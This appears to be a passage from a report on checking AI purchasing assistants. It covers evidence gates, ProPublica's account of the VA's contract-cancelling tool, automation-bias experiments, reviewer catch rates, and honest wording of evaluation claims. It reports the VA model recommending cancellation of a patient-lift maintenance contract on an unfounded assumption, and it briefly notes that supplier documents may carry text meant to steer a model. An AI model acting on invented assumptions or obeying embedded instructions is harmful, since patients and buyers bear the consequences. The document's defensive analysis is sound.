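Before a product can be checked against a standard, someone has to decide which clauses apply to it. Ding and Lindén (2025), in *An NLP-based System for Automated Compliance Analysis and Requirement Classification*, built a tool for this at Volvo Penta, which makes engines and power systems for boats and industrial machines. The tool searches for links between each clause and the project's description, then uses a language model to determine whether the clause is a requirement and whether it applies.

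One test used 256 clauses from a safety standard for industrial trucks, which senior compliance engineers had already classified for one project. The best combination used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Over five runs, it found an average of 94.3% of the applicable clauses, and 72.3% of the clauses it selected did apply. In one run, it missed 7 of the 138 applicable clauses and wrongly included 48 others.

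For an evidence gate, the 7 missed clauses are much worse than the 48 false alarms. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary check, but a missed clause never reaches the list, so nobody asks for evidence of compliance with it. Ding and Lindén traced the false alarms to missing project information, such as which clauses were the responsibility of the truck's manufacturer rather than Volvo Penta. A fuller product description might therefore help as much as a better model.

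All six Volvo Penta employees interviewed said they would use the tool, but only with human oversight. One estimated that it could save 30% of the time, while others feared "double work" if they still had to verify every clause. The test results support both views. An engineer who read only the 179 selected clauses would have 30% less to read but would miss 7 requirements. To find those 7, the engineer would have to read the other 77 clauses as well.

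A purchasing department can partly avoid this choice because it buys similar products repeatedly. An engineer can check the whole standard once for acid pumps, using the model's list as a cross-check. The gate can then reuse the approved list until the standard or the intended use changes.

### How a gate can fail

A system that requires evidence before approval can still approve a bad product if the model misreads the documents. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (Mushkani, Bérard and Koseki, 2026) tested this on drawings, specifications and product documents from 29 building projects. In the system tested, missing or uncertain information could never produce a pass. But when a document contained a fault, the models overlooked it and passed the document in 41% to 52% of cases on average, depending on the set of tasks and the images they received.

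Mushkani and colleagues conclude that the systems are unsuitable for approving documents on their own. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stronger ones have since come out. The tests did not require the models to link each finding to a passage, as a full evidence gate would. Repeating the question did little to prevent errors. Even when at least four of five runs agreed, 43% to 80% of the decisions were wrong, depending on the model and the images.

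Missing pages are easier to handle if the software records what the model has read. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model ran 396 checks of 11 loan applications against bank rules. Its "missing information" results came mainly from references to documents it could not open. A purchasing system should therefore search the company's own files before asking the supplier for a document again.

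The loan study also found a subtler error, in which the model correctly identified an exception to the bank's policy but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the exception. A purchasing model might similarly accept an expired certificate because the supplier had disclosed that it was expired. Software that compares the dates would reject the certificate regardless of the disclosure.

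The standards a supplier cites need to be checked against a current register, in case they have been superseded. A supplier's data sheet could accurately describe bolts made to GB/T 16674.1-2004, but the 2016 edition has replaced that one, according to the entry from Code of China. Software can detect the old edition, but an engineer has to decide whether the bolts are still acceptable, which may depend on the contract or on the machine they are for.

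Careful reading will not reliably expose a good forgery, because a forged certificate can contain all the right words. The quotation check by Hölter and colleagues confirms only that the quoted words are in the document, and even a one-letter quotation can pass if it matches. The buyer should confirm an important certificate with the body that issued it, using contact details from somewhere other than the certificate. Supplier documents can also contain text written to influence the model, so the system should treat their contents as claims to check and never as instructions.

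A gate can also be too strict. In the billing tests, the software discarded 21 verdicts because they lacked a valid quotation, and 19 of those had been correct. Small error rates add up when a product has many requirements. Suppose a pump meets all 20 of its requirements, but the gate wrongly returns "unknown" for each one 5% of the time. If these errors are independent, the chance that the pump gets through without a delay is:

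0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The gate would hold up almost two thirds of the suitable pumps. A buyer whose production manager is waiting for a leaking pump to be replaced may enter an invented expiry date in the form, or split the order to stay below the spending limit. The records would then be worse than without a gate, because they would show evidence that does not exist.

The plant can reduce the temptation by blocking orders only when evidence for a binding requirement is missing, and by giving buyers an official way to request exceptions. For example, a named engineer could release an order with a missing flange drawing and record the reason. The plant should allow no exceptions for the motor's explosion protection or for sanctions checks. If engineers keep releasing orders with the same missing document, either the requirement is unnecessary or the company is looking for the document in the wrong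 place.

### Contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

In 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a language model to judge contracts without such a gate. The VA runs hospitals and other services for veterans. A presidential order in February gave it 30 days to review its roughly 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, wrote the first version of a tool for the review by his second day in the job. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the list of contracts the tool flagged.

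The tool used older OpenAI models and gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. It was instructed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but the instructions did not explain how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

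An evidence gate would have caught several of the errors that ProPublica found:

| Error | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|
| The tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 | Software takes the value from the public spending database and raises an alarm when many contracts have the same value |
| The model judged long contracts by their first few pages | Software compares the length of the document with the text that the model received, and any unread part makes the result "unknown" |
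| The model flagged a contract although it had found none of its details | "Not found" counts as "unknown", which cannot justify a cancellation |

The contract in the last row covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had marked every field as "not found" but still recommended cancellation, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services".

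Missing evidence should block whichever step could hurt someone. When a plant buys a pump, that step is accepting the product, but when a hospital considers ending the maintenance of its patient lifts, it is the cancellation.

Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and told ProPublica he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output. He said no contract ended without human review and VA staff had corrected the wrong values. The VA also said its employees reviewed each decision several times. But ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. It is unclear how much the tool influenced those decisions. ProPublica reported that Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had listed.

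The evidence requirement would not have caught one type of error. The tool flagged contracts for internet service even though the model had correctly identified what they were for. Following its instruction, the model classified an internet connection as several steps removed from patient care. More documents would not have changed this result, so someone who knew how a hospital works had to correct the instruction.

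## Making human review catch errors

The US Department of Veterans Affairs defended its contract tool partly by pointing out that staff had reviewed every decision. Many companies will say the same about their purchasing assistants. The value of such review depends on the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, which a company can only find out by measuring it.

### What a reviewer needs

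In the pump's file, the offer listed motor M-90 but the certificate was for the M-80. To catch such an error, the reviewer has to know why the difference matters. They also need the certificate itself, because the assistant's summary may contain only "Zone 1 certificate attached". Finally, they need enough time to open the certificate and compare the type numbers.

The reviewer must also have the authority to stop an order, even when the production manager is waiting for the pump, and must not be penalized for using it. If refusing an order requires a page of reasons while approving it takes one click, or if the company counts refusals as delays in the reviewer's annual appraisal, the reviewer has an incentive not to check closely. EU law requires some of these conditions for high-risk AI systems, but a reviewer of pump orders needs them just as much.

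### Approval, exceptions and audits

A person can approve every decision before it takes effect, handle only the exceptions that the system or a rule flags, or audit a random sample of decisions afterwards.

| Form of review | Suitable purchases | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every decision | A small number of orders where one error could injure someone or break the law, such as motors for explosive atmospheres | Takes the most time, and attention may fade when almost every recommendation is right |
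| Exceptions | Many orders whose errors usually leave a visible sign, such as a missing or expired document | Nobody sees a wrong recommendation that raises no flag |
| Audit of a sample | Many cheap orders that the plant can return or correct, such as standard gaskets | The plant finds an error only after placing the order |

*Flowr* (2026) describes a supermarket ordering system whose purchasing agent writes the orders and flags uncertain items for a person to check before confirmation. Supply chain managers rated the orders 4.7 out of 5 on average and particularly valued the flags. However, the rating does not show how many unflagged items were wrong.

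Disagreement between repeated runs can also flag outputs for human review. Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers* describes a 2026 study of 123 supplier proposals for IT contracts in Ohio. Three language models agreed fairly well with the human evaluators on whether a supplier met the requirements, and their scores changed little between runs. Their scores for qualities such as innovation and past experience varied much more. Supply Chain Now recommends human review when scores are unstable. Like running a request twice, this misses errors that a model repeats in every run.

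### How often people miss a machine's errors

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation, long before language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One of the report's examples is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people.

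The task was similar to checking a data sheet. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these figures to control the errors. They scored only the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counts as valid, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Reviewers of pump orders might similarly notice a mistyped part number but miss that a genuine certificate is for the wrong temperature class.

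Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. But in a purchase, accepting a dangerous motor is much worse than questioning a good one, so refusing should take as little effort as approving. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. AI sceptics caught more errors than people with favourable attitudes to AI, but also rejected more correct figures.

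The participants were online workers, and qualified engineers might do better. All the suggestions were labelled as AI, so the experiment cannot show whether people would be more critical of a colleague's work. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, but a purchasing assistant might be wrong only once in 30 or 40 cases. In laboratory baggage-screening tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so reviewers may also catch a smaller share of purchasing errors when those are rare.

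More time does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose to 71%, below the model's 75% on its own.

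In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, again slightly below the model's 75%. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have found support for one of the model's claims and taken it as support for the conclusion. A reviewer makes the same mistake by confirming that the motor's certificate is genuine and still valid without comparing the type number.

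Ten other people did the research without any AI answer and also averaged 73%. The best two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, and both models date from 2023. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder to spot.

### Professionals and their own work

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on dermatology questions. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

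When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the model. If at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions may explain part of the difference. In purchasing, a wrong recommendation with a real certificate attached may likewise be more persuasive than one with no evidence.

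In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

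The bias may be weaker when experts do their real work, because they know what a normal case looks like and can often judge the raw data directly. In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants depended less on the AI. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that studies disagree on whether domain experts show automation bias at all. It also criticises the field for using tasks without a realistic context and for testing too few of the people who would use the systems. A plant should therefore measure how many errors its engineers catch, even if they have decades of experience.

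The experiment closest to purchasing is in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Its 69 participants played a classroom game in which they decided how much of a product to order over many periods without knowing future demand. A standard inventory formula suggested each order, and in some versions a language model could adjust the suggestion. The scores measure profit on a common scale.

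| Who decided on the order | Score |
|---|---:|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Model advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The same model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person advised by the formula and the model | 0.534 |

People who decided on every order did better than the model, partly because they stepped in when it failed to notice that a shipment had been lost. Occasional guidance did not help. This supports having a person approve each order, although each player managed only one product at a time and had no certificates or laws to check. No published experiment seems to have tested how often buyers catch a model's legal or safety errors.

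### From catch rates to remaining errors

Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 2.8% of them, or 280, are wrong. If reviewers look at every recommendation and catch 70% of the errors, 84 remain:

10,000 × 0.028 × (1 − 0.70) = 84

The residual error rate is then 0.84%. If e is the system's error rate and c the reviewers' catch rate, the general formula is:

residual error rate = e × (1 − c)

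To reach a residual error rate of 0.1%, the reviewers may miss only 10 of the 280 errors:

c = 1 − 0.001 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 0.964

A catch rate of 96% is far above the 82% that people achieved on simple spelling errors in the emissions experiment. Removing errors before they reach the reviewer is often easier. If an evidence gate stops 80% of them, 56 are left, and the reviewers need to catch 82% of those. The remaining errors will probably be harder to catch than average, though, because the gate removes the obvious ones.

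Now suppose the company halves the review time from ten minutes to five, and reviewers respond by reading half of the documents. If this also halves the catch rate, to 35%, the number of remaining errors more than doubles. A second reviewer can reduce it, but only by catching errors that the first one misses:

| Arrangement | Errors remaining | Residual error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reviewer with ten minutes per case | 84 | 0.84% |
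| One reviewer with five minutes per case | 182 | 1.82% |
| Two reviewers who each catch 70%, independently | 25 | 0.25% |
| Two reviewers who miss the same errors | 84 | 0.84% |

The effect of halving the time is an assumption, and the real effect could be smaller. The pathologists under time pressure did not reverse correct judgements more often. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer missed fewer errors after statistical adjustment, but the unadjusted correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

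If the company can pay for only five minutes of review per case on average, it could spend ten minutes on each case in the riskier half and none on the others. If that half contains 80% of the errors, the reviewers see 224 of them and catch 157, leaving 123 uncaught instead of 182. This works only if the company can tell in advance which half is riskier.

Even two people who work separately will often miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the 280 errors are typing errors, which a reviewer catches 82% of the time, and half are rule errors, which a reviewer catches 31% of the time. One reviewer then misses about 122 errors, or 43.5%. Squaring this average suggests that two reviewers would miss 53. In fact, they would miss about 71:

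140 × 0.18² + 140 × 0.69² ≈ 71

Nearly all of these are rule errors. If the second reviewer is a specialist who checks only the rules and catches 90% of the rule errors that the first reviewer missed, about 35 errors remain. A second reviewer with different knowledge can therefore be more useful than a second generalist.

### Comparing the remedies

*Deciding before seeing the model's answer* gives reviewers an independent opinion, but they may not keep it. The physicians and pathologists answered alone first, and some still gave up correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors received the AI's opinion either first or second. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone.

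The main benefit for a buyer is that the first answer stays on record. An engineer could enter "Zone 1, hydrochloric acid at 50 °C, DN 50" before opening the recommendation, and software could send any difference between the two to a second engineer, so the first could not quietly change their mind. Because someone has to do part of the work twice, this method suits explosion protection better than gaskets.

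Showing reviewers sources instead of explanations at least gives them something to check. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong AI advice 62.0% of the time without explanations, 62.5% when they saw which features had influenced the advice, and 70.9% when the explanation was a predicted outcome. *AI Consilium* also describes a study in which explanations that contained errors made doctors agree with the AI more often.

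Sources have their own risk, as the dermatology experiment shows. The reviewer should therefore see the complete certificate next to the requirement, rather than a passage the model selected. The reviewer should also answer a specific question about the certificate. For example, "Which motor type is listed on this certificate?" is harder to answer carelessly than "Does this document support the recommendation?"

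A variation is to show reviewers the case against the recommendation too. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. This did not significantly improve overall accuracy, but these participants did better on the questions the model got wrong. The second study tested a list of AI-generated research questions instead, which did not help.

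*Planting known errors* directly measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The plant could swap the certificates in some files, as in its acceptance test, and send them through normal review. Software must block the orders for these files in case a reviewer approves one.

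If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 60% and 79%. To show that the rate is at least 96%, they would have to catch 74 out of 74. The planted errors must resemble real ones, since a company that plants only spelling mistakes will overestimate how well its reviewers catch real errors. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors and uses the results to improve the process. If it used the results to punish people, reviewers might start rejecting everything that looks unusual.

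*Rotating reviewers* has the weakest support. It might keep reviewers from getting bored or too used to one supplier's paperwork, but none of the experiments here tested it. The plant may have only one engineer who understands explosion protection, and replacing that person every second week with someone less qualified would probably do more harm than good. Having that engineer alternate between reviewing and other work is a safer way to break up the routine.

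*A second independent reviewer* can substantially reduce the remaining errors, but only if the two reviews are truly independent. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's errors became more systematic when they started from a machine's suggestion. Agreement between two reviewers can then make the work look better than it is. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the model's recommendation nor the first reviewer's verdict. Because this roughly doubles the cost of review, the plant should reserve it for purchases where a single error could be severe.

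### When people make a good system worse

The strongest evidence against human approval in purchasing comes from a retailer of replacement car parts, where profitability fell by 5.77% when merchants overrode the company's data-driven tool (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*). *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) summarises another field experiment, in which an algorithm kept products in stock better than human buyers did while holding less inventory.

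Experiments with AI in other fields often give a similar result. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but it usually did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI. Chanda and colleagues' published figures imply that their model was right on 168 of the 192 questions that three physicians rated, or 87.5%. With its help, the physicians were right 82.6% of the time. The two figures cover slightly different sets of questions, but the physicians would probably have scored higher by always accepting the model's answer.

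However, the car-parts merchants did improve profits for products whose sales were still growing. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that the buyers could use their knowledge of the market to choose which products to stock, while the algorithm distributes the stock among the shops. The German plant could similarly have an engineer enter facts about the pump room, such as the solvent vapour, before the assistant starts.

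Average accuracy and profit also give little weight to rare disasters. Suppose the reviewers catch 70% of the 280 errors but wrongly refuse 2% of the 9,720 good recommendations. They stop 196 bad orders and 194 good ones, so the share of correct decisions hardly changes. The review is well worth having if the bad orders include motors that could cause an explosion, but probably not if they are all for the wrong size of gasket.

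The plant can estimate where the line falls. If ten minutes of review cost €10 and each wrong refusal causes €200 of delay, reviewing all 10,000 cases costs about €139,000:

10,000 × €10 + 194 × €200 = €138,800

This comes to about €700 for each of the 196 errors caught. Requiring approval of every case therefore saves money only if the average error caught would have cost more than that. If the system improves until only 0.1% of its recommendations are wrong, reviewers catch about seven errors a year, at about €20,000 each. Better models therefore weaken the case for approving cheap orders one by one, but they have much less effect on the case for checking a motor that could kill someone.

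Another objection is that companies use review mainly to have someone to blame. If the plant gives one buyer three hours a week, or about 150 hours a year, to approve all 10,000 recommendations, the buyer has 54 seconds for each. The participants in the emissions experiment spent about that long checking one figure in one table, and caught only 31% of the rule errors. After an accident, an investigator could use the buyer's signature to identify whom to question, but it would be poor evidence that anyone had read the certificate.

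None of these experiments tested companies' motives, but a company can check whether its own review is a formality. Its software can record how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they open the documents and how often they refuse approval. A refusal rate near zero could mean that the assistant is excellent or that nobody is checking, and the company can plant errors to find out which. If reviewers miss most of them, managers should either give reviewers more time and better information or stop calling the procedure a safeguard.

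### When a sampled audit is the better choice

A careful audit of a random sample of cases can be more useful than a hurried look at all of them. Approving 10,000 cases at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours. Auditing 5% of them for half an hour each takes 250 hours and gives the auditor time to open every document and call a supplier.

The audit directly finds only a small part of the errors, because 95% of the cases never reach the auditor. But many model errors share a cause. Suppose 100 of the year's 280 errors happen because the assistant misreads one manufacturer's data sheets. The chance that a 5% sample contains none of them is:

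0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

If the auditor recognises the first of these errors and traces its cause, the plant can fix that cause and search the log for the other errors. Two people who approve such orders one at a time may each see a few of the errors and treat them as isolated mistakes.

Sampling is the better choice when there are many similar orders, the plant can correct a wrong one cheaply, and a later check such as the goods inspection would catch most of the damage. It is unsuitable if the first error could be serious. Reviewers might find from a sample in March that the assistant approves unprotected motors, but someone may have installed one in January. A payment to a sanctioned supplier is also hard to undo.

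The plant could therefore leave repeat orders for gaskets to a monthly audit and have a buyer review only the pump orders with missing or conflicting documents. Before the plant buys any motor for the pump room, an engineer would still open the certificate and compare its type number with the order. An engineer would also compare the number with the motor itself before anyone switches the motor on.

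## Stating evaluation results without overclaiming

When a company tests its purchasing assistant, few of its managers and buyers will look at the test itself. Most will rely on a sentence in a memo or brochure, and if that sentence leaves out an important condition, they may use the assistant for tasks it failed in testing.

### Claims that outran their evidence

Workado, a company in Arizona, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the figure came from a genuine test on the wrong kind of text. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing and other everyday text but never tested it on such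 text. The students had already published results for non-academic text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

A vendor would make a similar mistake if it used a score on Chinese benchmark questions to advertise a tool for German pump orders.

Accuracy is easy to confuse with the share of AI-written texts that a tool detects, but accuracy also counts the human-written texts it classifies correctly. The FTC confused the two in a press release that gave 53% as the tool's accuracy on general text. In the complaint, 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the tool detected.

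Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order of August 2025 imposed no payment, but for 20 years Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if it has "competent and reliable evidence". This means tests or other expert evidence that qualified people produced objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must have sufficiently recent evidence each time it makes a claim, so a vendor under such an order would struggle to justify advertising last year's score after replacing the model. Each violation of the order can cost up to $53,088.

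DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and claimed that it could check a small business's website for legal violations if the owner supplied only an email address. Under the order in the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the company paid $193,000 and had to notify earlier subscribers. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order covers all of DoNotPay's online products that supposedly provide professional services, including engineering and consulting. DoNotPay would therefore need evidence before it could advertise a tool that "checks machinery like an engineer".

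Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, reports that Evolv, which makes weapons scanners, settled FTC allegations in November 2024 about its claims for the scanners. Some of the schools that had bought them got 60 days to cancel their contracts.

A buyer should not rely on a regulator to catch such claims. These orders bind only the companies that agreed to them, and the FTC acts after the advertising has appeared. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false statements about their capabilities. The standard of evidence for an AI performance claim is also unsettled, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025). Advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's tool and audits of DoNotPay's. The FTC declined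 both requests because the companies already had to have evidence before making a claim. Outsiders might never check that evidence unless a customer or an investigator asks for it.

German law also prohibits misleading advertising to business customers, but mostly competitors and trade associations enforce it.

### What a claim has to name

NIST's draft AI 800-2 advises evaluators to report *qualified claims*, which state a result together with its conditions and limits. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, this means giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalising beyond the evaluation's intended scope.

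Researchers at Princeton University support this practice and suggest that a claim also state whether the result supports *augmentation*, where a person stays involved in each decision, or *automation*, where the system acts alone. They advise against presenting a single run as proof of reliable performance and recommend reporting the worst outcomes as well as the average.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before testing, because this definition limits what they can claim afterwards. If the German plant tests how well its assistant reads data sheets, it cannot use the results to claim that the assistant is good at checking suppliers.

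For a purchasing assistant, a complete claim names eleven things:

| What to name | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| System and version | The buyer gets a newer model with different errors |
| Test date | The result is older than a change in the law |
| Questions and their source | Readers assume that the cases were like their own |
| Access to documents | Readers take a closed-book score for the score of a system with data sheets |
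| Number of runs | A lucky run looks like steady performance |
| Score with its uncertainty | A tiny lead looks like a real one |
| Severe errors, separately | A wrong motor counts the same as a wrong gasket |
| Weakest categories | A good average covers up a failure |
| Jurisdictions covered | Someone in Houston relies on a German result |
| Intended use | Nobody knows whether a person was supposed to check the answers |
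| Excluded uses | Buyers use the assistant for tasks that it failed |

### Rewriting a vendor's line

The figures in this example are invented. A vendor's brochure contains the following line:

> Our purchasing assistant is certified for procurement.

The vendor does have a certificate, but it is for the company's AI management system. It also has a test result. It could write:

> An independent body has certified our AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate does not cover the assistant's answers. In October 2026, we ran release 4.1 once on 500 past pump requests from German customers, with access to the data sheets. Two engineers judged 94% of the answers correct (95% confidence interval: 92% to 96%). Nine of the 30 wrong answers could have led to an injury, and most of the errors involved explosion protection. We recommend using the assistant to prepare decisions that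 an engineer then checks. We advise against letting it place orders or relying on this result outside Germany.

The most important change is to the word "certified". Certification applies to a defined object and specified requirements, and "procurement" is neither. The new version names the object the independent body assessed, then rules out the conclusion a hurried reader would draw from it.

The vendor also had to separate its own test from the independent audit. If the 94% appeared directly after the certificate, without the words "we ran", readers could assume that the auditor had measured it. The nine dangerous answers are 1.8% of all 500, which a buyer can compare with its own limit for severe errors. Because the vendor ran each request only once, the result does not show how often the assistant would change its answer if given the same request again.

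### Rewriting a leaderboard claim

The next claim uses the published IndustryBench results:

> Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best AI model for industrial procurement.

Gemini did come first, 0.012 points ahead of GPT-5.4. A claim that the evidence supports would be:

In the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2.083 out of 3 on IndustryBench and GPT-5.4 scored 2.071, a difference too small to rank them. Each model answered 2,049 Chinese questions once, without looking anything up. An automated check flagged 12.5% of Gemini's answers and 2.8% of GPT-5.4's as contradicting a safety-critical requirement. Both models were weakest on standards and terminology. The results can help a buyer choose models for further testing, but they do not show whether either model can approve a purchase or how well it knows European or American rules.

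The lead is easier to judge as a number of marks. Over the whole test, it comes to about 25 marks out of a possible 6,147:

0.012 × 2,049 ≈ 25

A model could gain almost the same lead by getting full marks instead of none on eight more questions. A lead this small is weak evidence that one model is better than another, so it doesn't justify the word "best".

A statement of the results should also leave out "industrial procurement", because the models answered short questions from memory and made no purchases. It should include the date because both developers have since released stronger models.

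The rewritten claim also includes the difference in violation rates, which the original left out. Gemini's rate was more than four times as high as GPT-5.4's, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some flags may be false alarms, so the claim describes them as results of an automated check, not as proven errors. Even so, a buyer choosing which model to test first would learn more from the violation rates than from the 0.012-point difference.

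### Rewriting an approval memo

In the German plant's 400-case test, the assistant got 388 requests right, but only 12 of the 20 on explosion protection. A manager then writes:

> The assistant passed our test with 97% accuracy and is approved for purchasing.

A better memo, with the missing details invented, would be:

> Buyers at the German plant may use release 4.1 of the assistant to shortlist products until 31 May 2027, if an engineer checks every recommendation before the order. They may not use it for requests about explosion protection. In November 2026, we gave the assistant access to our document store and ran 400 of our past German requests three times each. It answered 97% of the requests correctly in all three runs (95% confidence interval: 95% to 98%), but only 12 of the 20 about explosion protection. In five of its errors on those 20, it recommended ordinary motors for rooms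 with flammable vapour.

The permission and the ban now come before the score, because buyers need them most. This is an approval for augmentation because an engineer checks the assistant's output, and the same results would not justify letting the assistant order anything by itself.

The overall score also depends on the mix of requests. Explosion protection made up only 5% of the test. At a company where it made up half of all requests, the same assistant would be right about 79% of the time:

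0.5 × (376 ÷ 380) + 0.5 × (12 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.79

The manager could also have dropped the 20 explosion-protection cases and reported 98.9% for the other 380. This would be honest only if the memo barred the assistant from explosion-protection purchases and gave the result for the dropped cases. A vendor that leaves out its worst category and then sells the tool for every kind of purchase is doing what the FTC accused Workado of doing.

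### An approval record for the pump

The memo covers the assistant in general. Each regulated purchase also needs a record that links every claim to its evidence. For the HX-40, the plant could fit it on one page:

> Order: one HX-40 pump with M-90 motor, for Zone 1 of the pump room in Germany
>
> Date of record: 4 December 2026
>
> Role of the assistant: shortlisted the pump and summarised the data sheet; did not assess explosion protection

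| Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk | Control relied on | Who accepts the risk | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant is good enough to shortlist acid pumps | November test: 376 of 380 cases right, without explosion protection | It recommends an unsuitable pump | An engineer checks every recommendation | Head of purchasing | 31 May 2027, or when the model changes |
| The lining resists the acid at 50 °C | Manufacturer's data for 50 °C, received 27 November | The acid gets hotter than planned | Temperature alarm on the tank | Process engineer | When the acid or its temperature changes |
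| The motor is suitable for Zone 1 | Certificate for the M-90, confirmed with the body that issued it | The supplier ships another motor | An engineer reads the type plate before anyone switches the motor on | Explosion-protection engineer | When the certificate or the zone plan changes |
| The supplier, its owners and its bank are not under EU or US sanctions | Lists and register extract of 4 December | A new listing | Repeat the check before ordering and before payment | Compliance officer | End of 4 December |
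| The complete pump conforms to EU law | None yet; the declarations come with the finished pump | They are missing or name another pump | Software blocks installation | Nobody yet | Not yet valid |

A real record would have names instead of job titles.

Only the first row depends on the assistant's test, so even a perfect result would leave the other four unchanged.

The fourth of December is a Friday. If the buyer places the order the following Monday, the sanctions check will have expired and someone will have to repeat it. Purchasing software can enforce this if the dates are in fields it can read.

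The last row has no name because nobody should accept a risk before the evidence exists. The process engineer can accept a small chance that the manufacturer's data are wrong, but nobody at the plant can make a known breach of the law lawful by accepting it.

The plant should also file any contrary evidence, such as the supplier's first certificate, which was for the M-80. The FTC requires Workado to keep evidence that supports its claims as well as tests and complaints that call them into question. If a file contains only supporting documents, it is hard to tell later whether anyone looked for problems.

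### What to demand from the vendor

The plant can complete the first row of such a record only if the vendor provides enough information. A vendor may offer standard documentation, for which NIST has drafted templates. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) includes fields for the model's version, intended use, evaluation results and retirement date. But in its detailed template for models, the fields for unsuitable uses, confidence intervals and changes after release are optional, so a vendor could follow the template and still leave out much of what a buyer needs to know. The draft also covers only the model, not the search tools, software checks and other parts of a complete system.

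The buyer should therefore put its demands into the contract:

- the result for every test case, with its category, the system's answer and the mark
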